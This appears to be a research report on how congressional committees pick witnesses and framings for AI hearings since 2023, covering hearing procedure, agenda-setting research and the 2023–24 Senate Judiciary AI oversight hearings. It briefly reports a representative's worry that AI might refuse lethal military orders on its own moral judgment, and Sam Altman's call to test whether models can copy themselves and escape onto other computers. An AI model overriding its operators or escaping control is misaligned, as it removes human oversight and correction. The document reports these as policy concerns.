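# Which AI Risks Congress Hears About: Witnesses and Framings in Hearings since 2023

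## How a hearing is arranged and who picks the witnesses

In a congressional hearing, a committee of the US House of Representatives or the Senate takes statements from invited witnesses and questions them, usually in public. The party with more seats in a chamber holds the majority on nearly every committee there and supplies its chair. The leading member from the other party is called the ranking member. Since 2023, committees in both chambers have held many hearings on artificial intelligence. Some witnesses have warned of mass catastrophe, others of harms that AI already causes, and others of losing a technological race with China. What members hear depends a good deal on who testifies, which a chair and a few staff members largely decide in advance.

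### From topic to transcript

Staff usually start with a memo to the chair. According to a checklist in the Congressional Research Service's *Senate Committee Hearings* (2026), a series of short guides by Congress's nonpartisan researchers, the memo covers the need for the hearing, its scope, the outcome the committee expects, possible witnesses and "political considerations". If the chair approves, the committee sets a date and gives notice. A House chair must announce the date, place and subject at least a week ahead, unless the ranking member agrees to shorter notice or the committee votes for it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *House Rule XI and Committee Rules That Govern Committee Markups and Hearings* (2025).

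The wording of a hearing's subject favors some topics over others. *Converting Energy into Intelligence* (2025), the official record of a House hearing on April 9, 2025, has a subtitle that ends in "American Global Competitiveness". A witness at that hearing could still talk about fraud or bioweapons, but would be straying from the announced topic, and some House committees require members to keep their questions to the subject.

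Witnesses testify only by invitation. Staff look for candidates and often interview them before the chair sends a formal letter. The Congressional Research Service's *House Committee Hearings* (2015) explains that the chair can use this letter to specify which aspects of an issue the witness should address. Committees sometimes try to cover every reasonable point of view and sometimes invite only people who hold a particular one. They also choose the order of speakers and may include a celebrity to attract cameras.

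Each witness then files a written statement. According to the guide to testimony in the Congressional Research Service's *Senate Committee Hearings* (2026), the Senate requires it at least one day before the hearing, while individual committees usually ask for it 24 to 72 hours ahead. Committees seldom limit the statement's length, but they do limit the spoken testimony, commonly to about five minutes. Witnesses therefore read a short version, and a risk that takes up three pages of the statement may get one spoken sentence or none.

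Questions follow, normally alternating between the parties. House members have a five-minute limit; the Senate has no chamber-wide limit, though several of its committees have adopted one. Staff draft many of the questions. *Committee Hearings* (2011), a House Rules Committee training sheet, advised members to ask interest groups for questions and to find out from a friendly witness "what questions they want to be asked". It acknowledged that opponents might accuse the member of reading a lobbyist's script. After the hearing, members often send further questions in writing, and the committee may print the answers with the transcript.

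### Who controls the list

The committee chair mostly decides who testifies. In *How Are Politicians Informed?*, the political scientists Ban, Park and You assembled records of 74,082 hearings and 755,540 witnesses from 1960 to 2018. They write that other majority members recommend witnesses and the chair makes the final decision.

The minority normally negotiates for a share of the witnesses. According to the 2011 training sheet, some House committees give it a third of the places and others give it one place per panel. Committees also differ on whether an administration official counts toward either side's share. On a panel of four, both formulas usually leave the minority with one witness. The choice of that witness then largely determines whether the minority's testimony covers discrimination, lost jobs or loss of control.

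A formal right backs the minority in this negotiation. Under the House's "minority witness rule", which dates from a 1970 reform act, a majority of the minority members can demand at least one day of testimony from witnesses of their own choosing, provided they ask before the hearing ends. Senate Rule XXVI has a nearly identical provision, which exempts the Appropriations Committee. Members rarely invoke either. The Congressional Research Service's *House Committee Hearings* (2025) calls the House version a "backstop" against a majority that refuses the minority's requests. It is a fairly weak backstop because the chair still picks the day and place, the committee majority still judges what testimony is relevant, and some House committees' rules treat the right as satisfied once the chair has let the minority call a single witness. A few committees give members more say. Senate Finance, for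 example, lets every member choose witnesses, according to the guide to arranging witnesses in the Congressional Research Service's *Senate Committee Hearings* (2026).

An invitation has no legal force, so an invited chief executive can usually decline. Most people accept, because testifying lets them put their views before the public. If someone refuses, the committee can issue a subpoena, a legal order to appear, but committees seldom do so outside investigations. Depending on the committee, the power to issue one rests with the chair, with the chair and ranking member together, or with a majority vote. Enforcement is slow because, in the House, the committee must recommend a finding of contempt, the full House must pass it, and a federal prosecutor must then decide whether to bring a case. The House Oversight Committee was only at the first of these steps when it scheduled a session for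 September 15, 2026 on holding the financier Leon Black in contempt for defying subpoenas. A chair who wants an AI company's cooperation has little reason to start this process over one hearing. The minority cannot start it alone, which limited what Democrats could achieve in 2026 when they asked for chief executives to testify under oath.

The minority has some leverage when members of the majority vote with it. *Mapping Minority Investigative Powers in Congress* (Rapallo, 2026) lists the right to move for a subpoena among several tools open to the minority. This tool has worked on the House Oversight Committee. The committee passed seven subpoena motions between July 2025 and April 2026, each with votes from both parties and against the wishes of Republican leaders, according to the House Oversight Democrats' staff memo *Republicans’ Loss of Operational Control of the Oversight Committee*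 (2026). The motions led to 18 subpoenas, mostly in the investigation of Jeffrey Epstein.

### Hearings and the meetings that resemble them

The Congressional Research Service's *Types of Committee Hearings* (2026) sorts hearings by purpose. In a legislative hearing, a committee gathers information for a bill that may not exist yet. In an oversight hearing, it reviews how the executive branch is carrying out policy. In an investigative hearing, it looks into suspected wrongdoing, and in a confirmation hearing, it examines the president's nominees. A field hearing is any of these held away from Capitol Hill. All of them follow the same chamber rules, and the committee doesn't have to write a bill afterward or base one on the testimony.

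Roundtables, forums and briefings fall outside most of those rules. The difference became an open dispute in 2026, when several House Oversight subcommittees began holding roundtables instead of hearings. Members sit at the same dais and speakers address them much as witnesses would, but speakers take no oath, the minority is not guaranteed any witnesses, and members cannot move for a subpoena. The Democratic memo, a partisan document, adds that these sessions leave no official record and presents the change as a retreat from votes that Republicans were losing. Glenn Grothman, a Republican subcommittee chair, said at a roundtable in March 2026 that both parties "make motions in the middle of the hearing" on unrelated topics, and that he wanted to keep to the subject. Both sides trace the change to the motions but disagree about the motive. The memo also acknowledges that most other committees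 had not made the change.

One of these roundtables, on April 16, 2026, dealt with "Artificial Intelligence and American Power". Its public record is scattered across the organisers' press releases, news reports, and documents that speakers chose to post, such as *Comments to House Oversight Regarding AI and American Power* (2026), by the president of ITIF, a Washington technology think tank. These sources show what some people said, but it is harder to learn from them who challenged the speakers or how they answered. Forums that the minority organises on its own leave similar records. Private briefings may leave less, often only the recollections of those who attended.

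### The record and its gaps

The best source for a formal hearing is the official print, which the Government Publishing Office puts online. It contains the testimony, usually the written statements, and often the later written answers and articles that members entered into the record. The print is edited, and several House committees let witnesses correct their words before publication. It comes out between two months and two years after the hearing, according to *C-QUERI* (Rudra, Magleby and Sikdar, 2025), and committees are not required to print one at all. Senate committees must post a transcript or a recording of an open session within 21 business days. For recent hearings, then, the usable material is video, written statements, and unofficial transcripts by news and transcription services, which may contain mishearings. House committees must post the written statements by the day after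 the witness appears.

House witnesses from outside government also file a disclosure under the Truth-in-Testimony rule. They report any federal grants and contracts, and payments from foreign governments, from the past 36 months that relate to the subject of the hearing. They also report any post as a director, officer or adviser of an organisation with an interest in that subject. They do not have to report a think tank's income from AI companies or private foundations, though a post they list may reveal the connection. The Senate guides mention no similar requirement.

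Researchers have turned the official prints into two large datasets. *CoCoHD* (Hiray, Liu and colleagues, 2024) covers 32,697 hearings held between January 1997 and January 2024, with transcripts for nearly all of them. Hiray, Liu and colleagues had to standardize committee names that the official files spelled inconsistently and add missing subcommittees. C-QUERI covers fewer hearings, 16,130, but splits the transcripts into about 3.3 million utterances and marks which are questions and which are answers. Rudra and colleagues checked 5,000 utterances by hand and found that their software had divided the speakers' words correctly in 94 per cent of cases. They also trained models to predict a questioner's party from the question alone. The models were right 59 per cent of the time, eight points better than always guessing the more common party, and more than 70 per cent of the time in some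 committees.

C-QUERI draws on transcripts available in April 2022, and CoCoHD stops in January 2024 with few printed hearings from the year before, so anyone studying AI hearings since 2023 has to read most of them one at a time.

Even a perfect transcript would leave out much of what shaped the hearing, including staff interviews with possible witnesses and the names of people whom the committee considered and dropped, or who said no. It also wouldn't show whether a member thought up a question or read it from a staff briefing book. Attendance is hard to establish too, because members come and go. Most Senate committees need only one senator present to take testimony, and the House minimum is two members. Rudra and colleagues found that the official data sometimes omit members and witnesses who were there. A transcript is therefore better evidence that a witness gave a warning than that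 the committee heard it.

### Three framings

A framing is a speaker's account of what the problem is, who causes it, and what kind of remedy follows. Most of what witnesses tell Congress about AI falls under three framings.

In the catastrophic-risk framing, AI is a possible cause of mass harm, either because people misuse it or because they can no longer direct it, correct it or shut it down. For example, a witness might tell senators that a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose models of its day, could guide a novice through making a pathogen.

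The near-term-harm framing concerns harms that are already occurring. Newsday reported that at the April 2026 roundtable, Representative William Timmons asked whether it should be illegal for AI to use a person's likeness in pornographic images, and Representative Yassamin Ansari raised AI's energy use.

In the competitiveness framing, AI is a contest, usually with China, and the main danger is falling behind or regulating too much. For example, in the notice for the same roundtable (Office of Rep. Burlison, 2026), the two subcommittee chairmen wanted to hear how AI could "promote American dominance" and what Congress could do to "relieve the strains on AI that hinder economic growth".

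Many statements fit more than one framing. If criminals use AI to break into a hospital's computers, a witness can describe the patients harmed, which is a near-term harm, or argue that the next model will do the same to a national power grid, which is a catastrophic risk. A witness may well do both. One speaker says "China will win" to argue against new rules for AI companies, and another says it to argue for tighter controls on chip exports and better protection against theft. Both use the competitiveness framing because the danger they describe is losing, but they want opposite things from Congress, so the remedy needs recording along with the framing. Representative John McGuire's worry at the roundtable is harder to classify. He feared that AI systems might stop US forces from taking lethal action because a model had concluded that it was immoral. That sounds like loss of control, but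 the harm he had in mind was a weakened military, which puts it closer to competitiveness.

This report therefore classifies statements rather than people, and one witness can count under two framings or all three. Timmons, for example, was one of the two chairmen behind the notice about American dominance, but at the hearing he asked about pornographic fakes. A single label for him would have missed one of these framings. Similarly, a company executive may warn of engineered pandemics in an opening statement and of Chinese rivals ten minutes later, so a witness's employer, though easy to look up, is a poor substitute for reading what the witness said. Answers need more care than opening statements because the member's question often supplies the framing and the witness merely accepts it. Opening statements are a better guide to what a witness came to say, though the chair's letter may have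 set the topic.

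## What research on agendas and witnesses predicts

Agenda-setting is the process by which some problems, and some versions of a problem, get officials' attention while others do not. Political scientists developed much of the theory by studying older subjects such as nuclear power, smoking and pesticides. More recently, researchers have counted the witnesses at tens of thousands of hearings, and two of them have run an experiment on AI policy. Most of this evidence concerns Congress before 2019 or state legislatures, but it supports some fairly specific expectations about who testifies on AI and what they discuss.

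### Choosing the fight

Schattschneider (1960), in *The Semisovereign People*, argued that the outcome of a political conflict depends on who joins it. When two companies quarrel in private, the stronger one wins. The weaker one may do better if it can interest the public, so the losing side usually wants a larger audience and the winning side a smaller one. Schattschneider thought that conflicts among a few pressure groups favored the upper class, because most people belong to none, and he hoped that competition between parties would counter this bias.

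He also described organisation as "the mobilization of bias", meaning that any institution's rules and habits make some conflicts easy to pursue and keep others out. He wrote that whoever decides "what the game is about" also decides "who can get into the game". A committee chair makes both decisions. If the chair announces a hearing on American leadership in AI, a chip company is a more obvious witness than a parent who blames a chatbot for a child's death.

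In the early 1960s, many political scientists measured power by watching who won when officials made decisions. In *Two Faces of Power*, Bachrach and Baratz (1962) argued that A also has power over B when A can confine public debate to issues that are "comparatively innocuous to A", so that B never gets to raise the issue that would hurt A. They called this nondecision-making. By this reasoning, an AI company may gain more from a year of hearings in which legal liability never comes up than from winning an argument about liability.

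An issue nobody raises is hard to study because it leaves no record. Bachrach and Baratz suggested that researchers begin with an institution's rules and customs and ask whom they favor. In Congress, researchers can also compare committees, since several hold hearings on the same technology. If witnesses before one committee discuss a harm at length and witnesses before another never mention it, the second chair's choices probably contributed to the omission. This is weak evidence, since the second chair may have left the subject to the first.

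### Waiting for an opening

For *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), John Kingdon interviewed people in and around the federal government who worked on health and transportation. He concluded that three streams of activity run through Washington more or less independently. In the problem stream, officials notice that something is wrong because a statistic has changed or a disaster has happened. In the policy stream, specialists draft proposals, criticise each other's and keep the ones that survive ready for use. The political stream consists of elections, changes of administration and shifts in the public mood. Occasionally a problem or a political change opens a "policy window", a short period in which people with a proposal, whom Kingdon called policy entrepreneurs, can join all three streams.

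As a result, policy proposals often predate the problems they are offered to solve. Advocates of licensing, liability or export controls may have held their views for years before an AI incident gives them a reason to present the same proposal again. Readers of hearing transcripts should therefore check whether a witness's remedy has changed or only the justification for it.

A focusing event is a sudden, visible incident that draws attention to a problem and creates a chance for new policy. An oil spill is a typical example. For AI, it might be a break-in that an AI agent carried out by itself. Such events affect who testifies because committees want to hear from people who know about the incident, including victims and investigators they would have had no reason to call before it happened.

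### Redefining an issue and moving it

Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones linked how an issue is defined to where officials deal with it. They called the prevailing public understanding of a policy its "image" and the institution with authority over it its "venue". Their main early example was civilian nuclear power. In the 1950s, a government commission, a congressional committee and the industry ran it largely among themselves, and most of the public associated it with progress and cheap energy. Critics then drew attention to accidents and waste, giving other committees, regulators and courts a reason to take an interest, and each new venue gave the critics another place to be heard. Baumgartner and Jones (1991), in *Agenda Dynamics and Policy Subsystems*, used the term "subsystem collapse" for cases in which groups that do not generally support an industry "intrude in the policy process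 in critical ways".

Unlike nuclear power, AI had no settled group of officials and companies to break up. Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, in *How New Issues Become Polarized*, studied how state legislators handled AI between 2019 and 2022 and found considerable cooperation between the parties. They attribute this partly to "subsystem shopping", in which advocates attach a new issue to whichever existing policy area has the friendliest politics. For example, an advocate might present an AI bill as a matter of insurance pricing rather than policing, where the parties already disagree. Academics whom both parties trusted also helped. The cooperation weakened as AI became attached to subjects already associated with one party, and as lobbying became better coordinated.

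The evidence for this is suggestive at best. Only 129 legislative offices answered the survey, out of 7,355 legislators contacted, and the case studies cover only bills that became law, in Idaho, Colorado and Illinois. Bills that died in partisan fights are missing, so the early period may look less partisan than it was.

Congress was already hearing about AI in those years, but mostly not as a catastrophic risk. Schiff (2024), in *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, identifies economic, geopolitical and ethical framings as especially prominent in early policy debate. The first two largely correspond to the competitiveness framing and the third to the near-term-harm framing. None of them matches the catastrophic-risk framing, so a witness who warned about loss of control in 2023 was probably raising a type of problem on which few members had an established position.

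### Hearings as a way to claim an issue

Venues matter inside Congress too, because committees compete for subjects. Talbert, Jones and Baumgartner's *Nonlegislative Hearings and Policy Change in Congress* (1995) draws on all hearings on drug abuse, nuclear power, pesticides and smoking from 1945 to 1986, and on interviews with committee staff. Strict rules determine which committee considers a bill, but committees have much more freedom to hold a hearing when there is no bill. A chair can therefore hold hearings on a subject that belongs to another committee, or to none, and use them to support a claim to future bills or to push a reluctant rival committee into acting. Talbert and colleagues found that jurisdictions shifted considerably, and that hearings without a bill were particularly important for redefining issues and taking up subjects that belonged to other committees.

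No committee in either chamber is devoted to AI. A chair who wants to work on it has to explain why it belongs to their committee, and the easiest way is to present AI as a new version of something the committee already handles. For a judiciary committee that is courts, liability and civil rights, and for a commerce committee it is industry and interstate trade. The House select committee on China is an extreme case, because it can hold hearings but cannot send bills to the floor. The theory predicts many hearings without bills, several committees covering the same topics, and framings that depend heavily on which committee holds the hearing.

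However, the data cover only four subjects and end in 1986. Party leaders have since taken some power from committee chairs, so a chair today may find it harder to use a well-publicised hearing to gain control of a bill.

### To learn or to make a case

The theories so far explain which subjects committees take up. There are two rival accounts of why they then call the witnesses they do.

In the learning account, members of Congress are unsure what a law will do. They divide subjects among committees so that some members can specialise, and those members look for people who know more than they do. Keith Krehbiel's *Information and Legislative Organization* (1991) is the classic statement of this account. LegBranch's *Learning about legislative learning* applies it to the environmental movement. It argues that members who want to write effective legislation should want the best available information,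 so movement groups with expertise should testify more often when a committee is considering a specific bill.

In the other account, the chair already has a position and calls witnesses who will support it in public. In *How Congress Gathers Information* (2025), a short introduction to their research, Ban, Park and You write that legislators choose witnesses who "align with their legislative goals and political interests". The hearing then serves mainly to persuade other members, journalists and voters.

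The two accounts predict different things about AI hearings. If committees want to learn, panels should include people who disagree about whether loss of control is a realistic danger, and a new chair from the other party should call roughly the same kinds of expert. Later bills should also show some influence from the testimony. If committees want to make a case, a chair who opposes new rules will call companies and think tanks that oppose them, and a chair who wants companies to be liable will call people injured by those companies' products. The witnesses should then change with the chair, even if the technology has not changed.

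A single hearing seldom settles which account is right. *Hearings on the Hill*, by Ban, Park and You, gives an example from a Senate hearing on AI in September 2023. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the subcommittee, thanked the witnesses and said he could "go down our framework and tie the proposals to specific comments" by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and others. Ban and colleagues offer this as evidence that testimony helps members develop legislation, and it may be. But a senator who had already decided on the proposals and wanted endorsements could have said the same thing. It would be more useful to know when the senators first made each proposal.

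Ban and colleagues combine the accounts, arguing that members always act as politicians but that political conditions sometimes give them a reason to learn. They name three: the chair has not yet committed the committee to a bill, the majority's party also holds the presidency, and party leaders have left committees with enough staff and expert support to find good witnesses.

### Who has testified since 1960

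To test this, Ban and colleagues sorted the witnesses in their hearing records into 18 types. They did so by matching the witnesses' stated affiliations to more than a million names of organisations, compiled from lobbying disclosures, records of political donors, federal staffing data and other lists. About 3 per cent of witnesses had no recorded affiliation. The table combines the 18 types into the nine broader groups that Ban and colleagues use for their charts.

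| Group | Share of witnesses, 1960–2018 | Types included |
|---|---|---|
| Federal officials | 25.0% | Federal departments and agencies |
| Business | 17.0% | Corporations (8.9%), trade associations (6.5%), agriculture (1.6%) |
| Local government | 11.6% | State and local officials, school officials |
| Congress | 9.8% | Members and congressional agencies |
| Membership associations | 9.4% | Veterans' groups and similar bodies |
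| Research | 8.5% | Universities and think tanks |
| Nonprofits | 7.5% | Advocacy groups such as the Environmental Defense Fund |
| Labor unions | 2.3% | Unions and their federations |
| Other | 8.9% | Private citizens, health care, lawyers and lobbyists, courts, Native American, religious and international bodies |

Business has historically accounted for about one witness in six. That is a useful baseline for judging industry's role in AI hearings, but government witnesses lower every other group's share. Excluding federal, congressional, state and local witnesses, business makes up nearly a third of the rest. A panel of four outside witnesses that includes one company executive and one trade association representative therefore has a business share only moderately above the historical norm.

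The mix of witnesses has changed slowly. Federal officials have always been the largest group, while the share of researchers has grown and the shares of membership associations and local governments have fallen. The total number of witnesses has dropped far more. The House total peaked at 29,665 in the 1977–78 Congress, and by the end of the period Congress was hearing about a fifth as many witnesses as at the peak. Ban and colleagues suggest several possible causes, including a cut in the number of subcommittees in 1995 and the transfer of power from committee chairs to party leaders. With fewer witnesses called, each invitation probably matters more.

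The mix of witnesses also varies a good deal by committee. Federal officials dominate at the House committees on armed services, foreign affairs and veterans' affairs. Business witnesses are relatively more common at the Agriculture, Energy and Commerce, Small Business and banking committees. If AI goes to Energy and Commerce, members will probably hear more from companies than if it goes to Armed Services, even if no one intends that.

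### When committees call analytical witnesses

Ban and colleagues call testimony analytical to the extent that it consists of falsifiable statements about the policy under discussion. Using House transcripts from 1997 to 2016, they estimated this as the share of a witness's words that came from a list associated with analysis and fact-finding. Federal officials and researchers scored highest, and private citizens and religious representatives lowest. The gap is modest, since in an average testimony of 1,923 words, a federal official used about 32 more of the listed words than a private citizen did.

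This measures how witnesses speak, not whether they are right. A witness who gives a confident but mistaken technical forecast of AI progress could score well, while a parent who reads out an accurate record of a child's conversations with a chatbot could score badly. Yet the parent would probably tell the committee something it could not learn from a specialist.

With that caution, the results for House legislative hearings fit the first condition. When no bill was attached, committees called relatively more federal officials, researchers and corporate witnesses. When there was a bill, they called more witnesses overall and a more varied set, with larger shares from labor unions, trade associations and membership associations. Ban and colleagues interpret this as a move from learning about a subject to finding out who will support or oppose a bill. The result for corporations is the most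 relevant to AI, because most of Congress's early hearings on a new technology have no bill attached. A company's chief executive may therefore help define the problem, while unions are better represented later, once there is a bill to debate.

When the president's party did not control the House, the share of federal officials among witnesses fell by 2.6 percentage points. The share of researchers rose by 2 points, from an average of about 9 per cent, and the share from within Congress rose by about 1 point. The drop in officials appeared mainly on issues that the president had emphasised in State of the Union speeches. Republicans controlled the House under a Democratic president in 2023 and 2024, so AI hearings in those years should have relied somewhat less on officials and more on universities and think tanks than those of 2025 and 2026, when Republicans held both the House and the presidency.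 An effect this small would not be visible in a handful of hearings, because replacing one witness on a panel of four changes the shares by 25 points.

Evidence for the third condition comes from the closure of the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress on science and technology until the new Republican majority abolished it in 1995. Two House committees had relied on it heavily: Energy and Commerce, and Science, Space, and Technology. Ban and colleagues compared them with committees that had rarely used it. After the closure, the two committees' share of witnesses from universities and think tanks fell by at least 24 per cent relative to the others. The likely reason is that finding good technical witnesses takes staff who know the field, and Congress cut committee staff at the same time. With only two affected committees, some other change particular to them in 1995 could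 have contributed. Still, both committees claim jurisdiction over AI, and the finding suggests that they may depend more than they once did on witnesses who put themselves forward.

Democratic House majorities called more witnesses from unions and fewer from trade associations than Republican ones, but Ban and colleagues found no difference in the shares of federal officials or researchers. These categories are broad, so they can miss changes in what members hear. For example, a civil rights scholar and an economist from a free-market think tank both count as researchers.

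### What happens to experts at the witness table

In the book, Ban and colleagues report that testimony contained more analysis when more members attended and spoke, and less as the committee became more polarised. They also found that in House hearings on climate change, officials, academics and think tank staff cited research evidence extensively.

In *Scientists in Congress*, a 2026 conference paper, Ban, Park and You identified university and think tank witnesses in hearings from 1997 to 2018. They scored members' questions for analytical engagement and for grandstanding, meaning statements that mainly send a political message. Members of both parties grandstanded more when questioning researchers, especially those from think tanks and on polarised issues. Republicans grandstanded more than Democrats and engaged less with the analysis, particularly when the witness came from a university.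 Members whose constituents had less formal education also grandstanded more toward researchers. If AI has become more partisan, as Jacobson and colleagues found in the states, a professor who testified in 2023 may have faced less grandstanding than one who testifies on the same subject in 2026.

Ban and colleagues count universities and think tanks together, but Dye's *Academic Utilization and Issue Novelty* gives a reason to separate them. It argues that academics can study a problem before politicians care about it, because other academics judge their work. Think tanks and agencies need to show donors or political superiors that someone used their analysis, so they tend to wait until politicians are interested. Academics should therefore face little competition from them when an issue is new, and more later.

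Dye tested this on hearings from 1969 to 2021, using summaries from the Policy Agendas Project, an academic database, to measure how far each hearing's language departed from that of earlier hearings on the same broad topic. Academics from research universities appeared at only 21 per cent of hearings. Their predicted share was about six percentage points higher at a hearing with clearly unfamiliar content than at a familiar one, after allowing for the type of hearing and the chair's party. The shares of think tanks and federal agencies were lower at hearings with unfamiliar content. Dye's data end before the wave of AI hearings, but they imply that professors should be most prominent in the first AI hearings, with think tanks replacing some of them as the subject becomes routine. AI might depart from this pattern because much of the leading research takes place inside companies, and company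 scientists could fill the role that academics have filled on other new subjects.

### Stories and expert information

The only experiment on how legislators respond to different presentations of AI involved state legislators. *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (Schiff and Schiff, 2024) describes the study. In late 2021, Schiff and Schiff worked with a nonpartisan AI think tank to email all of the roughly 7,300 US state legislators. They randomly varied the email among six versions and invited legislators to a webinar on AI that December.

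Some versions of the email told a story, either about the growing competition between the United States and China or about the mistaken arrest of Robert Williams because of facial recognition software. Others gave neutral expert information with fact sheets. The emails also differed in whether they covered AI's economic and geopolitical implications or its social and ethical ones. A comparison group received only basic information about the think tank and a link to its website. Schiff and Schiff recorded whether legislators clicked on the story or fact sheet, clicked to register for the webinar, or attended it.

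The stories raised engagement by about 30 per cent over the comparison email, and expert information did no better than the stories. Legislators in both parties engaged as much with social and ethical content as with economic and geopolitical content. Legislatures with more staff and longer sessions engaged much more overall. Legislators in states that had not yet passed an AI law were also more likely to respond.

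The most useful finding for understanding Congress is that neither framing had an advantage. If members in general are about as interested in a wrongful arrest as in China, a series of hearings on China probably reflects what chairs and party leaders want to discuss more than what interests members. The finding also helps explain why committees call witnesses who have little analysis to offer. At a Senate hearing on children's online safety in February 2023, for example, Senator Dick Durbin introduced the witnesses Kristen Bride and Emma Lembke as people "personally impacted by this issue".

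The experiment has serious limits as a guide to hearings, though. A click shows that someone in the office, possibly an aide, was curious, but not that anyone changed their mind or their vote. The 30 per cent increase is relative, so it represents few people if few legislators open such emails. None of the frames that Schiff and Schiff describe presented AI as a possible cause of catastrophe. They also sent the emails a year before ChatGPT's release, when most legislators had little reason to hold a view on AI.

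Winett, Niederdeppe and colleagues (2021), in *When “Tried and True” Advocacy Strategies Backfire*, found that narrative messages could reduce state legislators' support for the early childcare policies they were meant to promote. This result and Schiff and Schiff's may well both be right, because Schiff and Schiff studied engagement with a message rather than support for a policy. A witness with a painful story may get members' attention and still leave some of them less willing to back the proposed law.

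### Predictions for the AI hearings

The research suggests five predictions that individual cases can test, at least roughly. Six cases are too few to confirm a difference of two or three percentage points, so the relevant evidence is the direction of any change and whether the explanation fits the order of events.

1. Framing follows committee jurisdiction. Members of a committee that handles courts and consumer rights should hear mostly about injuries and liability, and members of a committee on China mostly about China, even when the same company or the same model is under discussion. If witnesses use much the same framing in front of every committee, the prediction fails.

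2. A change of majority changes the witnesses. Republicans took control of the Senate in January 2025 and already held the House, so Senate panels should have changed more than House panels. The presidency changed hands at the same moment, which makes the comparison less clean, because a new administration can shift the agenda in both chambers. On the historical evidence, the change should be easier to see between unions and trade associations, or in the views of the chosen experts, than in the overall number of researchers.

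3. Focusing events bring in outsiders. After a death, a leak or a break-in that receives wide coverage, committees should call people who have no regular place in AI policy, such as relatives, victims and investigators. Companies should find it harder to keep the discussion on ground that suits them. If the same executives and think tanks testify after the incident as before it, the event gave familiar witnesses a new topic and did little else.

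4. The cast changes as the issue ages. Early hearings without a bill should feature academics, officials and individual companies. Later ones, and especially those on a specific bill, should feature more think tanks, trade associations, unions and membership groups.

5. Testimony affects a bill mainly when the chair has not yet settled on one. Where a hearing came first, a witness's proposal may turn up in the text. Where the chair had already published a bill or taken a firm position, witnesses should mostly be repeating arguments that the chair has made before. This is the closest the cases can come to a test between learning and making a case, and it requires the date of each proposal as well as its wording, since a witness may have taken the idea from the committee's own staff.

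## The Senate Judiciary hearings on AI oversight, 2023 and 2024

The Senate Judiciary Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, and the Law held six hearings on AI oversight between May 2023 and September 2024. Democrats controlled the Senate, so Richard Blumenthal of Connecticut was chair and Josh Hawley of Missouri was the ranking member. Both are former state attorneys general, and they cooperated unusually closely for leaders from opposite parties, announcing hearings and writing bills together.

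| Hearing | Witnesses | Main framings in the testimony |
|---|---|---|
| Rules for AI, May 2023 | Sam Altman (OpenAI), Gary Marcus (New York University), Christina Montgomery (IBM) | Near-term harm, some catastrophic risk |
| Principles for regulation, July 2023 | Dario Amodei (Anthropic), Yoshua Bengio (University of Montreal), Stuart Russell (Berkeley) | Catastrophic risk |
| Legislating on AI, September 2023 | William Dally (Nvidia), Brad Smith (Microsoft), Woodrow Hartzog (Boston University) | Near-term harm, competitiveness |
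| The future of journalism, January 2024 | Danielle Coffey (News/Media Alliance), Jeff Jarvis (City University of New York), Curtis LeGeyt (National Association of Broadcasters), Roger Lynch (Condé Nast) | Near-term harm |
| Election deepfakes, April 2024 | David Scanlan (New Hampshire secretary of state), Zohaib Ahmed (Resemble AI), Ben Colman (Reality Defender), Rijul Gupta (Deep Media) | Near-term harm |
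| Insiders' perspectives, September 2024 | Helen Toner (Georgetown), Margaret Mitchell (formerly Google), William Saunders (formerly OpenAI), David Evan Harris (Berkeley) | Catastrophic risk and near-term harm |

None of the 21 witnesses worked for the federal government, historically the largest source of witnesses. None represented a union either, although both senators listed job losses among their main concerns.

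### May 2023: a sentence about extinction

Blumenthal opened the first hearing by playing remarks written by ChatGPT and spoken in an imitation of his voice by software trained on his floor speeches. He then listed harms that had already happened, including housing discrimination, voice-cloning fraud and the harassment of women, and said that perhaps his "biggest nightmare" was the loss of huge numbers of jobs.

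The witnesses also said little about catastrophe in their opening statements. Altman, whose company makes ChatGPT, spoke of "serious risks" in general terms and suggested that the government license and test models above a capability threshold. Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has founded AI companies, described election lies, bad medical advice and a suicide in which a language model seemed to have played a part. Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy officer, wanted rules for risky uses of AI rather than for the technology itself.

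Blumenthal brought up extinction by reading out a sentence Altman had published in 2015, which called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". According to the official transcript in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024), he then told Altman, "You may have had in mind the effect on jobs". He called that effect his own biggest nightmare and asked whether Altman shared the concern.

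Altman answered the question about jobs by saying that he expected a significant effect but thought better jobs would follow. He described GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, as "a tool, not a creature". The exchange had begun with a sentence about human extinction, but by the second answer, from Montgomery, it had turned to retraining and IBM's online courses.

Marcus objected, though his own testimony had mostly been about the present. "Sam's worst fear I do not think is employment", he told Blumenthal, adding that Altman had never said what it was and that the committee ought to find out. Blumenthal let Altman answer again. Altman replied that he feared the industry would "cause significant harm to the world" and that this could happen in many ways, but he didn't name one. Hawley then asked whether language models could be used to manipulate voters.

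Blumenthal may have misunderstood the sentence, or he may have steered it toward a danger that his constituents would recognise. The second seems more likely, because late in the hearing he mentioned having talked to Altman privately and said that the danger from more capable systems "may be closer than a lot of people appreciate". Altman had two chances to describe loss of control to the senators and did not do so.

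Most of the other senators focused on present harms. Hawley had compared AI to the atom bomb in his opening remarks, but the harms he later listed were lost jobs, invaded privacy, manipulated behavior, manipulated opinions and degraded elections. He asked, "Did I miss anything?" and then turned to the proposal for a six-month pause in AI development.

John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, came closest to asking directly about catastrophe. He told the witnesses to assume that a "berserk wing" of the AI community could use the technology to kill everyone, and asked each of them for two or three reforms. Montgomery proposed disclosure of training data and performance. Marcus wanted a safety review like the one for new drugs, an agency with the power to recall products, and money for safety research. Altman asked for a licensing agency, independent audits, and tests of dangerous abilities, such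 as whether a model can copy itself and escape onto other computers. That example was his most specific comment on loss of control at the hearing.

In his exchange with Mazie Hirono, a Hawaii Democrat, Altman moved the discussion in the other direction, from a near-term harm to a possible catastrophe, without changing his remedy. Hirono asked how licensing would protect the country from harmful content, such as a fake picture of Donald Trump's arrest. Altman said that such images should carry labels. She pointed out that this would not take a licensing scheme. He agreed, and explained that he wanted licences because artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can do, was coming. "I agree", Hirono said, and began talking about the major harms that AGI could cause. Licensing could appeal to senators who feared quite different things, which probably helped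 it win support so quickly. Lindsey Graham, for example, liked it because building a nuclear plant also requires a licence.

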